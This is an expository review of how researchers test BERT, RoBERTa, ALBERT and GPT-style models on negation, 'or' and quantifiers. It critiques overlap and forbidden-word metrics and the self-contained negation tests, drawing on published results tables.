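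The figures for larger k are harder to interpret because Kalouli and colleagues give no formula. They describe the results as the percentage of pairs "with overlapping predictions" among the first k. Read literally, this would count any pair whose two lists share at least one word, so the robin pair would score 100% for k = 5 instead of 40%.

The negation results don't fit this reading well. ALBERT had the same top word for 42% of the negation pairs, and the figure was still 42% for k = 10. On the literal reading, the other 58% of pairs would have shared none of their top ten words, which is hard to believe of sentences about the same subject. It is more plausible that the figure is the average share of common words, as in the formula above, so that ALBERT's top-ten lists had about four words in common on average. However, no figure in the table falls as k grows, which gives some support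 to the literal reading, since an average could fall. The two readings agree for k = 1, so the overlap@1 figures are the safest to use.

Kalouli and colleagues conclude from the overlap that the models neither learn nor account for what these function words do. This conclusion depends on whether the sentences in each pair conflict, and in many pairs they don't.

### Words that fit both sentences

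One negation pair is "Maria is a mother with a ___" and "Maria is a mother without a ___". Nothing else is known about Maria, so "car" is a sensible completion of both. The completed sentences would contradict each other if they described the same Maria at the same time, but the model receives each prompt separately, and nothing in either one indicates that they do. A prompt about where Cairo is located doesn't have this problem, because almost every text that mentions Cairo refers to the same city.

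Singh, Goel and colleagues, in *Probing Negation in Language Models*, use a small calculation to show that even a model that treats "not" correctly may give the same top answer for a sentence and its negation. Suppose "The boy likes to eat ___" and "The boy does not like to eat ___" could each be about either of two boys. The probabilities might be as follows.

| | Fruits | Vegetables | Meat |
|---|---|---|---|
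| First boy likes | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| First boy does not like | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Second boy likes | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Second boy does not like | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Either boy likes | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Either boy does not like | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

For each boy, adding "not" changes the most likely word. If the text is equally likely to be about either boy, the model should average their probabilities, which makes "fruits" the most likely word in both sentences, with a probability of 0.40. If the text is about the first boy 90% of the time, the most likely word changes from "meat" at 0.47 to "fruits" at 0.56.

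Overlap is therefore a fairer measure when the subject is a known person, place or event. It can also work for an unknown subject if the answer is the same for every possible subject. Singh and colleagues give the example of "The diesel car does not consume ___", where "diesel" is wrong whichever car the speaker means.

The coordination pairs have a different problem, which is that any word that makes "Joe is a dolphin and an ___" true also makes "Joe is a dolphin or an ___" true, because anything in both sets is in at least one. The two sentences conflict because of Hurford's constraint and the tendency to understand "or" as "not both". A model that predicts "animal" for both has produced an odd sentence with "or", and a model that predicts "octopus" for both has produced a false sentence with "and", but overlap counts both errors the same way. With occupations instead of animals, repeating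 a word might not be an error, since "Joe is a cook and a sailor" and "Joe is a cook or a sailor" could both be true.

The word "an" may also raise the overlap, since only words that begin with a vowel sound can follow it. Few words for animals begin that way, and "animal" is an obvious choice. This could partly explain why coordination had the highest overlap in all three models.

For quantifiers, "soles" is a true completion of both "All shoes have ___" and "Some shoes have ___". These sentences conflict only if "some" means "some but not all", as Kalouli and colleagues point out. "All" and "no" do conflict, but Kalouli and colleagues report one figure for both types of pair, so readers cannot tell how much of the overlap comes from pairs whose sentences can both be true.

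Grammar may have lowered the overlap for quantifiers as well. After "All cooks", a model should predict a plural verb such as "cook", and after "No cook", a singular one such as "cooks". A model that ignored the quantifiers but followed the grammar would therefore predict two forms of the same verb. These would count as different answers unless the comparison ignored verb endings. The low overlap for quantifiers is therefore weak evidence that the models understand them better than "not" or "or".

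### Improvements that overlap misses

Even where two sentences do conflict, overlap@1 registers only a change of the top word. Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

| | "A robin is a ___" | "A robin is not a ___" |
|---|---|---|
| bird | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| fish | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Odds of "bird" against "fish" | 80 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

If "bird" is still the top word in the negated sentence, overlap@1 counts the pair as a complete failure, even though "not" has made "bird" much less likely and "fish" ten times as likely. The model has learned something about "not", but too little to get the answer right. *How Language Models Process Negation* describes real models in which "not" nearly always shifts the odds in the right direction but often leaves the wrong answer more likely than the right one.

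Using longer lists doesn't solve this, and it can make overlap high even for an ideal model. For "Lexus is owned by ___", BERT-large's top three predictions were "Toyota", "Renault" and "Nissan". "Renault" and "Nissan" are wrong here but right for "Lexus is not owned by ___", so an ideal model could move "Toyota" to the bottom and leave everything else in order. If it did the same for every prompt with one right answer, nine of its top ten words would stay the same and overlap@10 would be 90%.

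Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, give a reason to expect such lists. They point out that negation brings to mind a set of relevant alternatives. For instance, "The capital of France is not Marseille" conveys that the capital is some other city. A good completion of a negated sentence will therefore often be a word that is plausible but wrong in the affirmative one.

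Asher and Bhar tested 51 example prompts from Kassner and Schütze, including "A teacher is most likely teaching at a ___", where "school" came first with and without "not". BERT-large repeated its top answer in 30 cases and RoBERTa-large in 32. They then replaced the models' own predictions for negated sentences with a rule. The rule takes the top five words for the affirmative sentence and changes each probability p to 1 − p. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.80, "Toulouse" 0.15 and "Marseille" 0.05, the new values are 0.20, 0.85 and 0.95. (These need not add up to one, because each now measures how acceptable a separate denial is.)

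This rule reduced the repeated answers to zero, but reversing a list always changes its top word. The same five words appear before and after the reversal, so overlap@5 would be 100% even though overlap@1 is zero. The reversal also doesn't guarantee a true answer. BERT-large's top three words for "Quran is a ___ text" were "religious", "sacred" and "Muslim". If the list had only these three words, the rule would produce "Quran is not a Muslim text".

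### Changed answers that are no better

The lowest overlap in negated LAMA, and so apparently BERT's best result, came from birth dates, where BERT-large gave the same top word with and without the negation in only 0.3% of cases. But Kassner and Schütze explain that the pattern "X (not born in ___)" is rare in ordinary text and that BERT's predictions for it were often nonsensical.

ALBERT's predictions show a different way to get a low score. Kalouli and colleagues found that it predicted similar words for "All cars have an ___" and "All buildings have an ___". In general, its predictions were similar across affirmative sentences and similar across negated ones. In the extreme case, a program could predict one fixed list of words for every affirmative sentence and another for every negated sentence. If the lists had no words in common, the overlap would be zero for every pair, even though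 the predictions didn't depend on what the sentences were about.

In sentences with "without", ALBERT's predictions depended mainly on the verb, so "A fly flies without ___" and "A bird flies without ___" gave similar lists. This could explain why its figures for negation were slightly lower than BERT's, though its overlap for negation was still 42%. RoBERTa had the same tendency, for example in sentences about cats and bears walking. Kalouli and colleagues illustrate these patterns with examples but do not measure how common they are.

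A test could compare different subjects as well as opposed sentences. "All cars have an ___" and "All buildings have an ___" should usually give different answers, and so should "All cars have an ___" and "No car has an ___". A program that used one fixed list of answers for "all" and another for "no" would pass the second comparison but fail the first.

Predictions can also change for reasons unrelated to meaning. Kalouli and colleagues noticed that extra spaces between words sometimes changed RoBERTa's predictions. Singh and colleagues point out that adding enough random noise to a model whenever "not" appears would also change its answers.

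Training a model to change its answers may not be enough either. *Understanding by Understanding Not* (2021) describes a version of BERT trained not to repeat the original answer when a sentence is negated. The developers used negated LAMA to measure how often the model's top prediction was wrong. Singh and colleagues later trained a simple classifier to separate true from false statements using this model's internal activity.

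After training on 1,000 affirmative statements, the classifier correctly classified 75% of new affirmative statements but only 19% of negated ones. A score so far below 50% suggests that it usually gave pairs such as "Germany is a member of NATO" and "Germany is not a member of NATO" the same label. Training a classifier on both kinds of statement raised its accuracy on negated ones, but only to about 60%. These results show that a model can learn to change its answers when "not" is added even though the word doesn't reverse the simplest internal signs of truth. The model may still represent truth in some more complex way.

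### Early results for generative models

In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) tested whether larger, left-to-right models had overcome these problems. Their main fill-in test had 3,360 negated prompts, such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ___". They checked each list of predictions against a set of wrong answers instead of comparing two lists. For the ibuprofen prompt, the wrong answers were "NSAID", "painkiller", "drug" and "medicine". Their score is the share of the top k words' total probability that falls on wrong answers, so lower is better. If a model's top two words were "drug" at 0.3 and "food" at 0.1, the score would be 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

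The smallest GPT-Neo model, with 125 million parameters, scored best in its family. GPT-J, with 6 billion, scored 0.083, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored 0.172. Truong and colleagues conclude that larger models were less sensitive to negation, and suggest that this was because the models had memorized more of their training text. But a small model may also have learned less about ibuprofen and so mention painkillers less often, with or without "not". Comparing these results with those for the affirmative prompts would help separate the two explanations.

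InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, scored 0.195 on this test, slightly worse than GPT-3. It did much better than GPT-3 when asked whether one sentence followed from another. On three sets of sentence pairs with negation, its accuracy was 64%, 55% and 77%, compared with 27%, 36% and 53% for GPT-3. Truong and colleagues caution that InstructGPT's training may have included similar tasks. Still, the results show that a model can get better at answering questions about negated sentences without getting better at completing them.

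These models are now several generations old, and Truong and colleagues had already noted in 2023 that ChatGPT did well on a small sample of difficult items. But the problem has not disappeared, since models still repeated answers in Yoon and colleagues' 2026 test.

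## Checking predictions against words the sentence rules out

If a model's predictions for two conflicting sentences overlap, the overlap doesn't show which sentence the model completed wrongly. One of the completions can also be false even when there is no overlap. Kalouli and colleagues therefore built a second test, the Semantic Dataset. It pairs each sentence with a list of words that the function word should rule out, so researchers can judge each prediction directly.

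### Finding sentences with forbidden words

Many sentences don't suit this test because almost any word fits. Kalouli and colleagues reject "John lives in Berlin or in ___", for example, because any prediction could be right. They accept "John was born in Berlin or in ___", which is usable because they marked one word, "Germany", as wrong and didn't try to specify the many acceptable places. The change of verb doesn't matter, since "John lives in Berlin or in Germany" is just as odd under Hurford's constraint.

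They generated the sentences from templates, as they had for the Inconsistent Dataset. The table gives two examples for each function word.

| Function word | Sentences | Example | Forbidden words |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 187 | A mom is not a ___ | mom, mother, woman, daughter, aunt and seven others |
| | | A designer does not ___ | design |
| without | 123 | A bird flies without ___ | wings |
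| | | John is a father without a ___ | child |
| or | 2,470 | Tina died in Beijing or in ___ | China |
| | | Kate is a cat or an ___ | animal |

The sentences with "not" (syntactic negation) mostly concern family relations and occupations, and those with "without" (lexical negation) mostly concern animals, their body parts and what they do. The sentences with "or", which make up 89% of the 2,780 sentences, combine a city with its country or state, or an animal with its category.

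The dataset has no sentences that test quantifiers. Kalouli and colleagues explain that even "all" isn't strong enough to make a sentence logically invalid in the real world. "All birds have antlers" is false, but so is "Some birds have antlers", so a model that predicts "antlers" is making a mistake about birds, not about "all". Still, sentences that test quantifiers seem possible to write. "Brown" is wrong in "All dogs are ___" but right in "Some dogs are ___", and "wings" is as clearly wrong in "No bird has ___" as in "A bird flies without ___".

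### Results for three models

The score, forbidden@k, is the share of sentences with at least one forbidden word among the model's top k predictions, so lower is better. Each cell gives forbidden@1, forbidden@5 and forbidden@10, in percent, for the base version of the model.

| Sentences | BERT | ALBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" | 41, 56, 60 | 14, 51, 60 | 48, 64, 71 |
| "Without" | 51, 72, 73 | 38, 63, 66 | 21, 31, 42 |
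| "Or" | 32, 73, 87 | 6, 31, 47 | 27, 68, 82 |
| Overall, as published | 41, 67, 73 | 19, 53, 58 | 32, 54, 65 |
| Overall, weighted by sentence | 33, 72, 85 | 8, 34, 49 | 28, 66, 79 |

The published overall figures appear to be plain averages of the three rows above them, except for ALBERT's 53%, where the average would be 48%. A plain average gives the 123 "without" sentences as much weight as the 2,470 "or" sentences. Weighting every sentence equally corrects this, but the result then mostly reflects "or", where a forbidden word makes the sentence odd instead of false. The separate rows are therefore more informative than either average.

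Which function word looks hardest depends on k, the number of top predictions checked. BERT has its lowest error rate on "or" when only the top prediction counts and its highest when the top ten count. This may be because "Tina died in Beijing or in ___" calls for a place name, so another city can easily rank first with "China" a little lower. Including "China" among ten place names seems a less serious failure than predicting "mother" first for "A mom is not a ___", but forbidden@10 counts each as one error.

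Forbidden@k can only stay the same or rise as k grows. *Beyond Distributional Hypothesis* (Jang, Mtumbuka and Lukasiewicz, 2022) scored a similar test by the share of the top k words that are wrong. If one of ten predictions is forbidden, this share is 10%, while forbidden@10 counts the whole sentence as a failure. Truong and colleagues later used the same prompts with generative models. The test leaves out types of fact for which a sentence and its negation can both be true, as with "Some adults are immature" and "Some adults are not immature".

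The two scores are identical for k = 1. Jang and colleagues measured 9.6% for BERT, 11.5% for RoBERTa and 4.2% for ALBERT on their prompts, again using the base versions. The same models scored 41%, 48% and 14% on the sentences with "not" in the Semantic Dataset. The models rank in the same order, but the rates are three to four times as high. One likely reason is that the Semantic Dataset's prompts are much easier, since a model that hasn't learned a fact is unlikely to repeat it after "not".

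### Predictions that follow the verb or the city

The scores for "without" are hard to interpret because ALBERT and RoBERTa tended to predict words associated with the verb. Kalouli and colleagues found that RoBERTa associated walking with shoes in sentences such as "A cat walks without ___". The test counts "shoes" as a success because "A cat walks without shoes" is true, but a model could produce that answer from the association between "walk" and "shoes" alone. RoBERTa's error rate of 21% on these sentences, compared with BERT's 51%, may be partly due to such associations. With only 123 sentences in the set, a few verbs could have a large effect on the error rates.

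For sentences about places, BERT always predicted names, and its error rate varied with the place. When a sentence ruled out a state, BERT still made that state its top prediction more often for Texas, California, Arizona and Florida than for Indiana, Tennessee and Minnesota. Kalouli and colleagues suggest that BERT's training text mentioned the first four states together with their cities more often, which would make the difference an effect of co-occurrence.

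They did not count the pairs, however, and "Texas" may be a more common word than "Indiana". If so, BERT should also predict "Texas" more often than "Indiana" after a city in another state. If the link between the city and the state matters, "Texas" should be more likely after "Dallas or in" than after the same phrase with a city in another state. This comparison would distinguish the two explanations without access to the training text.

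### What similarity between words can show

Kalouli and colleagues also looked inside the models for the cause of the errors. BERT represents each word in a sentence as a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the base version. It recalculates these vectors in each of its 12 layers, so a word's vector comes to depend on the words around it. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors u and v point in the same direction:

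cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |u| and |v| are the vectors' lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors at right angles have a similarity of zero.

Kalouli and colleagues used vectors from layer 11 to compare each predicted word with the other words in its sentence. For "All insects have ___" and "No insect has ___", predicted body parts showed no similarity to "all" or "no", but less fitting predictions such as "died" and "eaten" did. When a predicted word was about equally similar to every word in the sentence, the sentence usually did not rule it out. They conclude that related content words, such as "insects" and a body part, reduce the function word's influence on the model's predictions.

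This is a reasonable hypothesis, but a word can influence a prediction without resembling the predicted word. For example, "not" could make "bird" much less likely without making their vectors any more similar.

It is also unclear whether these vectors affected the predictions. A blank has only one vector in each layer, but the published charts show different similarities for different words predicted for the same blank. The model must therefore have processed each word separately, presumably after the researchers put it into the sentence. If so, the similarities describe how BERT represents the completed sentence rather than how it predicted the word.

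Cosine similarity can also be too low for frequent words. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared BERT's vectors for the same noun or verb in two sentences. For the most frequent tenth of their examples, people judged the meaning to be the same in 54% of pairs, but a cutoff based on cosine similarity classed only 25% as the same. "Not" and "or" are more frequent than almost any noun or verb, so their similarity to other words may also be too low. The frequency of "no" can't explain why it was more similar to "died" than to body parts, but differences in frequency among the predicted words might.

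### What attention weights can show

Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each word of a sentence when it updates the vector of another word. Each layer of BERT's base version has 12 attention heads, which calculate separate sets of weights. Kalouli and colleagues averaged these sets within each layer for sentences such as "A mother is not a ___" and "Joe comes from Athens or ___". The first word received the most attention in every layer. Attention to "not" and "or" rose only in the middle layers, which earlier research had linked to grammar. The researchers take this as a sign that the upper layers, which should deal with meaning, do not take the function words into account.

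Other explanations are possible. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe heavy attention to the first token as a general tendency of large language models, so the attention to "A" or "Joe" may have little to do with these sentences. An average over 12 heads can also hide a single head that attends strongly to "not". The middle layers could also pass information about "not" into the vectors of neighboring words, and the upper layers could then use it without attending to "not" again.

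*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews a long debate about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Some researchers changed the weights drastically and got the same predictions. Others found that removing heads with high average weights had little effect, while some heads with low average weights were essential. Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention weights are useful for forming hypotheses, but that researchers have to change part of the model to find out what causes its behavior.

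In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in four small generative models. This raised the attention to these tokens by 16% to 24% over short distances but brought no consistent improvement in the measures they tested.

One of the models, OPT-1.3B, clearly used prepositions. Replacing them with line breaks usually lowered the probability of a later word more than replacing the same number of content words did. Yet extra attention to function words helped this model over short distances and hurt it over longer ones, with a net effect of about zero. The experiment did not include "not" or "or", and the results for two of the models come from only two runs each. Still, the results suggest that the amount of attention a word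 receives may not be a good measure of how much the word matters.

### Errors and successes with other causes

A forbidden prediction may also come from missing knowledge about the world. A model that has learned how "or" works but not that Athens is in Greece could still produce "Mark was born in Athens or in Greece". Kalouli and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. A simple check would be to have the model complete "Athens is a city in ___" first, and to keep only the cities it places correctly for the test.

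A model can also pass by predicting something irrelevant. "A mom is not a problem" and "A mom is not a the" both pass because neither contains a forbidden word. ALBERT had the lowest error rates for "or", but it also tended to predict similar words for different sentences, so Kalouli and colleagues warn against concluding that it does better than BERT.

A sentence with more forbidden words is also more likely to fail. "A mom is not a ___" has twelve forbidden words and "A designer does not ___" has one. Suppose each forbidden word had a 10% chance of appearing in the top ten, independently of the others. The designer sentence would then fail 10% of the time and the mom sentence 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%, even though every forbidden word was equally likely to appear.

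The lists also omit some wrong answers. Kalouli and colleagues read "A mom is not a ___" as a statement about every mom, so they forbid "grandmother" and "bride". On this reading, "A mom is not a doctor" is also false, because some moms are doctors, but "doctor" is not on the list. "Mother" and "woman" are much clearer errors than "bride", and a test limited to such words would be easier to interpret.

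Some sentences that the test treats as wrong can be true. Kalouli and colleagues note that "The painter does not paint" is possible, but argue that a model should mostly have learned what is typical and so shouldn't rank "paint" among its top ten predictions. "John is a father without a child" could describe a man whose only child has died. People also tend to mention that something is missing when others would expect it, so "without" often comes before the kind of word that the test treats as wrong.

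### The missing comparison

Most importantly, Kalouli and colleagues do not report how often the forbidden words appear without the function word. BERT's top prediction was forbidden in 41% of the sentences with "not". The table shows three invented rates for the same sentences without "not".

| Forbidden word ranked first without "not" | With "not" | Effect of "not" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41% | Removes more than half of these predictions |
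| 41% | 41% | No overall effect |
| 20% | 41% | Makes them about twice as common |

In the first case, the model has learned a good deal about "not" but applies it unreliably. In the second, "not" has no effect on the model's predictions, unless it stops the model from predicting the forbidden word in some sentences and makes it predict that word in others. To rule this out, researchers would have to publish the results for each pair of sentences as well as the totals.

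In another test, Jang and colleagues gave models prompts for a synonym or an antonym, such as "happy is the synonym of ___". BERT's base version repeated the given word in 41% of the antonym prompts and 38% of the synonym prompts, so its tendency to copy had little to do with which of the two it was supposed to give. The antonym result alone could have suggested a particular problem with opposites.

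Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, measured how often a model ranked the original answer first in LAMA, where that answer is right, and in negated LAMA, where "not" makes it wrong. They report both rates, and "reduction" is the relative fall from the first to the second.

| Model | Wikidata facts: without "not" | With "not" | Reduction | Common sense: without "not" | With "not" | Reduction |
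|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.5% | 22.3% | 24% | 12.7% | 3.2% | 75% |
| BERT-large | 30.0% | 24.9% | 17% | 15.2% | 4.1% | 73% |
| RoBERTa-base | 11.9% | 11.4% | 5% | 14.8% | 2.9% | 81% |
| RoBERTa-large | 15.5% | 14.3% | 7% | 18.3% | 4.6% | 75% |

On Wikidata facts, RoBERTa-base responded less to "not" than BERT-base did. Adding "not" lowered the rate at which it gave the original answer by 5%, compared with 24% for BERT-base. It still made half as many errors with "not" as BERT-base, because it gave the original answer much less often even without "not". The earlier *Understanding by Understanding Not* reports similar rates for BERT-base, 29.1% without "not" and 21.4% with it.

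Random answers after "not" would also lower the error rate, so a large reduction doesn't prove understanding, as Rezaei and Blanco point out. They further trained RoBERTa-base to distinguish the real next sentence of a passage from a version with a negation added or removed. Its error rate on negated Wikidata facts fell from 11.4% to 0.3%, while its accuracy on the original facts barely changed.

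They also tested the model on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain negation. Each passage comes in several versions, some of which change the meaning. After the extra training, and further training on CondaQA itself, the model answered a question correctly for every version of a passage 17.6% of the time, up from 2.4% without the extra training. This is a large improvement, but much less impressive than an error rate of 0.3%.

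Testing "or" requires a different comparison, because the sentence makes no sense without it. One option is to change the city. Under Hurford's constraint, "Germany" should be less likely after "John was born in Berlin or in" than after "John was born in Madrid or in". A model that has learned only co-occurrence should show the opposite pattern, because "Berlin" and "Germany" often appear together.

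People don't follow such constraints perfectly either. *France or Spain or Germany or France* compared contexts in which repeating a country was redundant with contexts in which it was not. In the redundant case, people read that someone kept thinking about visiting France, Germany and Italy, "but especially France". They then completed a sentence that listed the three countries with "or" and ended in another "or". Of 117 people, 33 (28%) wrote the repeated country. When the context gave each mention a separate purpose, such as moving there early or late in life, 86 of 119 (72%) wrote it.

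The words "especially France" may have encouraged some of the redundant answers, and repeating a word is not quite the same as naming the country of a city. But the 28% suggests that a model doesn't need a rate of zero to match people on "or". The larger of the study's 12 language models generally showed the same contrast, repeating the country when the context gave a reason to and avoiding it when it was redundant.

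## Tests that state the relevant fact in the prompt

When BERT-large completed "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", it seemed to have ignored "cannot". Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) argue in *Context Matters* that the prompt's lack of context may explain this answer. People read "Birds cannot fly" in a default setting, such as a primary-school biology class, where it is false. But someone watching an ostrich could say it about the birds in view, and it could also appear as a wrong option in an exam or a claim that the next speaker corrects. Such uses may be more common than "Birds cannot breastfeed", which is true but hardly anyone has a reason to write. A model that predicts "fly" may therefore have learned what "cannot" means but have no way to tell which situation the sentence describes.

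*The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (Kletz, Amsili and Candito, 2023) describes the problem as a conflict between negation and stored facts. A model may associate birds with flying so strongly that the association outweighs the effect of "cannot".

The remedy is a self-contained test, in which the prompt states the fact the model needs. One of Gubelmann and Handschuh's prompts begins "Jessica is an architect who doesn't like to sail" and continues "However, she does like to ___". The model can't learn what this Jessica likes from its training text, so it has to rely on the prompt, which rules out "sail".

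### The first self-contained test

Gubelmann and Handschuh wrote 43 templates and filled them with common American first names and 91 professions. They chose the verbs by having each model complete a separate sentence, such as "Jessica is a printer and she likes to ___". RoBERTa-large gave "draw" the highest probability, 21%, so they tested it with a prompt in which Jessica doesn't like to draw. Because the model was already inclined to predict "draw", it had to use the negation to avoid that verb. Other prompts used verbs that the model had ranked much lower.

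In the affirmative prompts, Jessica "tries to draw as often as possible", and the second sentence is "So, she really does like to ___". "Draw" is a natural answer, though not the only one. The score is the repetition rate, the share of prompts in which the model's top prediction is the verb from the first sentence.

The best result came from a version of RoBERTa-large that Gubelmann and Handschuh had trained further on more than 300,000 Wikipedia sentences that each contained a negation and a word such as "but". This model repeated the verb in about 8% of the negated prompts and 52% of the affirmative ones. Most of the other models also repeated verbs less often after a negation.

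The 8% is an average over easy and hard prompts. A prompt is easy when the model was unlikely to predict the verb anyway. When the verb was the model's top prediction, the error rate was almost 14%, and for less likely verbs it was under 3%. For a version of BERT-large with the same extra training, the corresponding rates were almost 40% and about 2%.

Gubelmann and Handschuh also put distracting sentences between the two halves of the prompt. After a sentence saying that many other people like the activity, the further-trained RoBERTa-large made errors in no more than 12% of cases. After the unrelated sentence "Today is Tuesday and the Sun is shining", it made errors in 30%.

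In another variation, the second sentence was about someone else, as in "Cleopatra does like to ___". Both versions of RoBERTa-large now repeated the verb in about 86% of prompts. This is good evidence that they were not simply avoiding every verb that came after "doesn't like to". Gubelmann and Handschuh conclude that their best model understands negation.

### Words that gave the answer away

Kletz and colleagues object that the negated and affirmative prompts were not minimal pairs. Besides the negation, one prompt had "like to sail" where its counterpart had "tries to sail as often as possible", and "really" appeared only in the affirmative prompts. Some of the negated prompts continued with "However" and some of the affirmative ones with "So". These connectives show whether the second sentence will contrast with the first, so a model could rely on them instead of on "doesn't".

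Kletz and colleagues repeated part of the experiment without the connectives to find out how much such words matter. They used each model's first-choice verbs and tried "does" and "really" after both kinds of first sentence. The table gives the repetition rates in percent.

| Second sentence | RoBERTa-large: affirmative | RoBERTa-large: negated | BERT-large: affirmative | BERT-large: negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
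| She likes to ___ | 44.2 | 27.3 | 24.6 | 3.3 |
| She does like to ___ | 31.8 | 25.1 | 91.8 | 58.3 |
| She really likes to ___ | 94.1 | 25.3 | 99.6 | 73.6 |
| She really does like to ___ | 99.8 | 55.9 | 100 | 96.3 |

BERT-large repeated the negated verb in 3.3% to 96.3% of prompts, depending only on whether the prompt contained "does" and "really". A model can therefore look much more sensitive to negation than it is if the affirmative and negated prompts also differ in other words. Gubelmann and Handschuh's templates use "really likes to" in the affirmative prompts but "likes to" in the negated ones. BERT-large's repetition rates for these prompts differ by 96 points (99.6 − 3.3). When the second sentence is the same in both prompts, the difference is only 21 points without "really" and 26 with it.

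Another problem is that models often did not repeat the verb even without a negation. For a doctor named Maria who "tries to pad as often as possible", the top prediction for what she does like to do was "teach". When Maria "doesn't like to pad", it was "follow". The original test counts "follow" as a success, but "pad" was not the top prediction without the negation either. With "does like to" in the second sentence, RoBERTa-large failed to repeat the verb in 68% of the affirmative prompts, so in most cases there was no repetition for the negation to prevent.

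### The revised test, step by step

Kletz and colleagues then built the Self-Contained Neg Test, which uses a single pattern and varies only the negation. The procedure is as follows:

1. Combine 200 first names with 91 professions. This gives 18,200 combinations, such as Jessica and "dancer".
2. Add a verb to make an affirmative prompt, such as "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ___." Each verb has to be a single token for the model and to make sense without an object, which leaves 597 verbs for the BERT models and 106 for the RoBERTa models.
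3. Keep the verb only if the model's top prediction repeats it.
4. For each name and profession, pick at most 20 of the remaining verbs at random.
5. Add a negation to the first sentence, the second or both, and count how often the model still repeats the verb.

In step 3, both BERT models completed the example with "smoke", so their tests could include it. RoBERTa-base predicted "dance" and RoBERTa-large predicted "chat", so their tests do not include it.

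Because of this selection, every model repeats the verb in 100% of its affirmative prompts. The score for each of the other versions is

drop = 100 − repetition rate.

For example, if a model still repeats the verb in 30% of the prompts with a negation, the drop is 70. The table shows every version of the example about Jessica, including one that adds "very" instead of a negation.

| Change | Prompt | Does "smoke" fit? | Desired drop |
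|---|---|---|---|
| None | Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ___. | Yes | 0 by construction |
| Second sentence negated | Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She isn't happy to ___. | No | High |
| First sentence negated | Jessica is a dancer who doesn't like to smoke. She is happy to ___. | No | High |
| Both negated | Jessica is a dancer who doesn't like to smoke. She isn't happy to ___. | Yes | Low |
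| "Very" added | Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is very happy to ___. | Yes | Low |

In the version with two negations, which Kletz and colleagues call a double negation, each negation applies to its own sentence, so the two don't cancel out. Someone who doesn't like to smoke would naturally not be happy to smoke. A model that had only learned to change its answer whenever "not" appears would do badly on this version.

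The version with "very" measures how easily a model's answer changes when the meaning stays almost the same. The test needs this control because a rate that starts at 100% can only fall. If "smoke" was barely ahead of "dance" in the affirmative prompt, almost any extra word could put "dance" first.

### Results for four models

The table gives the drop for each model.

| Change | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
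|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second sentence negated | 3.6 | 44.7 | 27.7 | 64.7 |
| First sentence negated | 1.2 | 16.5 | 66.9 | 82.8 |
| Both negated | 1.5 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 43.5 |
| "Very" added | 25.5 | 42.9 | 23.3 | 26 |

Negation barely changed BERT-base's answers. It repeated the verb in 96% of prompts with "isn't happy to" and 99% of those with "doesn't like to", while "very" changed its answers far more often. BERT-large showed a drop of 44.7 for "isn't happy to", but this is weak evidence that it understood negation, because "very happy to" produced a drop of 42.9.

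RoBERTa-base responded clearly to a negation in the first sentence, but its drop for the second sentence was only slightly higher than for "very". (The text of the paper gives lower figures for RoBERTa-base than its table, which is the source of the figures here.)

RoBERTa-large did best, with drops of 82.8 and 64.7 where the verb was wrong and 26 for "very". It still gave the wrong verb in 17% of prompts with the first sentence negated and 35% of prompts with the second sentence negated.

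Its drop of 43.5 with both sentences negated is much too large, since the verb fits there. Even so, this result counts partly in the model's favor. If each negation had made repetition less likely independently of the other, the repetition rate with both would have been 0.172 × 0.353, or about 6%, but it was 56.5%. Adding the second negation made the verb a more likely answer again, so the model's response to one negation depended on the other.

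This doesn't prove that the model combined the meanings of the two negations. A model that copied the verb whenever the sentences looked alike would also repeat it with no negation or with two, and change it with one, because the sentences look less alike when only one contains "n't". BERT-large also repeated the verb far more often with two negations (90%) than the same calculation predicts (46%), even though it did poorly on the comparison with "very".

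### Prompts about two different people

The test also depends on "She" referring to Jessica, because no verb would be wrong if it could refer to someone else. Kletz and colleagues therefore replaced the pronoun with a name, as in this prompt: "Joyce is a designer who likes to smoke. Janet really likes to ___." What Joyce likes has no bearing on what Janet likes, so a negation in either sentence should make little difference. In other prompts, both sentences named the same person, so the negation should matter. The table gives RoBERTa-large's drops.

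| Change | Same name | Different names, same gender | Different names, other gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second sentence negated | 28.9 | 11.7 | 12.1 |
| First sentence negated | 64.1 | 1.9 | 10.8 |
| Both negated | 14.3 | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| "Very" added | 17.3 | 9.4 | 11.5 |

The results for negating the first sentence are the strongest evidence that RoBERTa-large has learned something about "not". If Judith doesn't like to drink, the model usually avoids predicting "drink" for Judith, but if Joyce doesn't like to smoke, it nearly always still predicts "smoke" for Janet. A model that copied verbs between similar-looking sentences should have changed its answer in both cases, because only one of the two sentences contains "n't". Negating the second sentence gives weaker evidence, because the drop for the same name was only about 12 points larger than for "very".

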